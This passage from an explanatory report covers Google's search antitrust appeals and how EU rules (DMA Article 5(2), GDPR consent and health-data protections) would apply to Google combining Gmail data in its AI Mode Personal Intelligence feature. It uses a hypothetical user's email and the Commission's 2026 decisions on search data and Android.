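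Google and the antitrust enforcers have both appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google share ad revenue with Apple and others. State enforcers argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

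Google wants the court to overturn the search monopoly verdict, arguing that competition on the merits never violates antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If the court agrees, Google's duty to share data would end too. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as December 9.

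The two sides also disagree about how to carry out the existing order. Google told the trial court that enforcers' proposed measures go beyond it, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### What EU law says about combining data

The EU has two laws that would apply if Google offered Personal Intelligence in AI Mode there. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data and applies to companies of any size.

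Article 5(2) of the DMA bans a gatekeeper from combining personal data from a designated service with data from its other services unless the user consents. It also bans using data from one service in another that the company provides separately. Google Search is a designated service, so the ban covers combining its data with data from any other Google service, including Gmail, which isn't designated.

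The European Commission and EDPB (2025) explain the article in draft guidelines. The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The draft sets two conditions:

1. The user must have a real choice between the personalized service and an equivalent, less personalized one. The second can be worse only where the missing data makes that unavoidable.
2. The user must give consent that meets the GDPR's standard. It has to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, so a box that is already ticked doesn't count.

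Under the GDPR, most companies can use personal data without consent if, for example, they need it to perform a contract or have a legitimate interest in using it. Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act removes those two options for gatekeepers that combine data. If a user refuses consent, the gatekeeper can't ask again for the same purpose more than once in a year.

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, a company must also collect data for specific, stated purposes and can't later use it in ways incompatible with them. The draft treats personalized content, personalized ads and service development as three purposes, each with its own opt-in.

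#### Maria's Gmail under these rules

Suppose Maria lived in Lyon and could use the feature under Google's published US terms. The last column of the table is an inference from the laws and the draft guidelines, because no authority has ruled on these terms.

| Requirement | Google's US terms | Would they satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user opts in | Off until the user connects an app | Probably |
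| People who refuse get an equivalent service | AI Mode works without connected apps | Probably |
| Each purpose has its own opt-in | One connection allows tailored answers and AI training, and may also affect ads | Probably not |
| Consent is explicit for health data | No separate step for health | Doubtful |
| Use stops when consent ends | Google can keep using saved history after the user disconnects | Doubtful |

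The third row shows the clearest problem. Maria can limit training and ads through other settings, but the draft requires Google to ask her before starting either. She should be able to accept restaurant suggestions and refuse the other two uses.

Article 5(2) allows some use of data between services that a company provides together, so Google might argue that Gmail supports Search. The draft limits this exception to closely connected functions, such as identification and payment, and to the data strictly necessary for them. Looking through years of email for favorite restaurants is hard to fit within those limits.

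Maria's hotel email also mentions her knee surgery. The GDPR gives extra protection to health data, and the EU's highest court has applied that protection to information that reveals a person's health indirectly. A pharmacy receipt could therefore count as health data even if it doesn't name an illness.

Maria can't consent on behalf of her sister, whose name is in the same email. Google would need another lawful basis for using the sister's data, most likely its legitimate interests. Google would then have to show that the use was necessary and that the sister's interests, including what she could reasonably expect, didn't outweigh its own.

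The data-advantage argument could also weaken Google's legal position. According to the draft, consent may not be freely given if a company's market position leaves people no realistic alternative. Google could answer that AI Mode works without Gmail and that other assistants can read Gmail too.

#### A right to move data

Article 6(9) of the DMA lets users move their data out of a designated service, or authorize another company to fetch it, with continuous and real-time access. Maria could use it to give a rival her search history. For her Gmail data, she would have to rely on the GDPR's narrower right to data portability or the access Google voluntarily offers, because Gmail isn't designated.

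### What European authorities have decided

The closest decision on Gmail data predates Personal Intelligence. In October 2023, Germany's competition authority accepted binding commitments from Google to give users a choice before combining their data across services. The commitments cover Gmail and other Google services not designated under the DMA.

The European Commission's 2026 decisions mostly concern data other than the personal data Personal Intelligence uses. On July 16, the Commission specified how Google must meet two existing duties under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), one on search data and the other on Android. The decisions are binding but carry no fines and don't find that Google broke the law, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

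#### Search data

Google had offered competitors search data since March 2024, but few wanted it. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). The data was on average 4.5 months old when it arrived. Google's method removed 90% to 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

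From January 2027, Google must share queries, the results people saw and what they clicked. It must also use a different privacy filter, which removes account details, exact times, unusually long queries and queries with rare terms, such as full names. Each remaining user must be in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language.

AI chatbots that search the web can apply for the data, although Google had opposed this. An applicant needs at least 50,000 average monthly search users in the EU. It must also have operated there for two years or, if it is less than two years old, have more than €50 million in investment. It can use the data to improve its search service, but not to train general-purpose AI models or profile consumers.

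These rules do little to reduce Google's personal-data advantage. A competitor might learn that people who search for Chicago weather in March often click on windproof coats, but not that Maria has a booking, because Google doesn't share individual search histories and the competitor isn't allowed to try to identify anyone.

#### Android

The Android decision could matter more for personal assistants. From July 2027, users will be able to start a rival assistant by voice and have it act in other apps, suggest replies in chats or answer questions about a place they recently visited. Suggesting replies and answering those questions depend on personal context from the phone. The Commission says 60% of EU users have an Android phone.

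#### Google's appeals and a separate ruling

Google opposes both decisions. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said the search order would expose private searches to "unfamiliar companies" without adequate anonymization or users' consent, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026).

In late September, Google appealed to the EU's General Court. It also asked the court to suspend the orders, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). An appeal doesn't automatically suspend an EU decision, so the January deadline stands unless the court grants Google's request.

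Privacy regulators had raised a narrower point in May, when Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, wrote to the Commission that the plan anonymized only the people who typed the queries. The GDPR still covers people named in the queries. The Commission accepts this. If someone searches for the soccer player Kylian Mbappé, for example, the rules hide the searcher's identity but not Mbappé's.

A week after the July 16 decisions, the European Commission found in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) that Google had broken the DMA by ranking its own services, such as flight and shopping comparison, more favorably in Search. That ruling concerns ranking, not personal data, and none of these decisions is about Personal Intelligence.

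### What commentators expect

*The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary on the search-data decision, welcomes the decision's privacy rules as stronger than those in the April proposal, which, for example, required groups of only 50 users. But it doubts that the final version fully meets the GDPR's standard, because a query of common words can still be unique to one person.

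It also expects Google to have a reason to delay. Competitors pay a price based mainly on Google's cost of sharing, so Google earns little from them and may lose users to them. The decision gives competitors no temporary access while they wait for a final price.

The rules on combining data are less settled, because the guidelines are still a draft. In March, the European Commission (2026) expected to adopt the final version in the last quarter of the year. The International Center for Law & Economics predicts that people would face many more consent requests under the draft, just as the Commission is trying to reduce cookie banners. The draft lets companies combine requests under both laws into a single process when the purpose is the same. Maria would still have to make three separate choices about answers, ads and training, whereas Google's US version has one "Connect" button.
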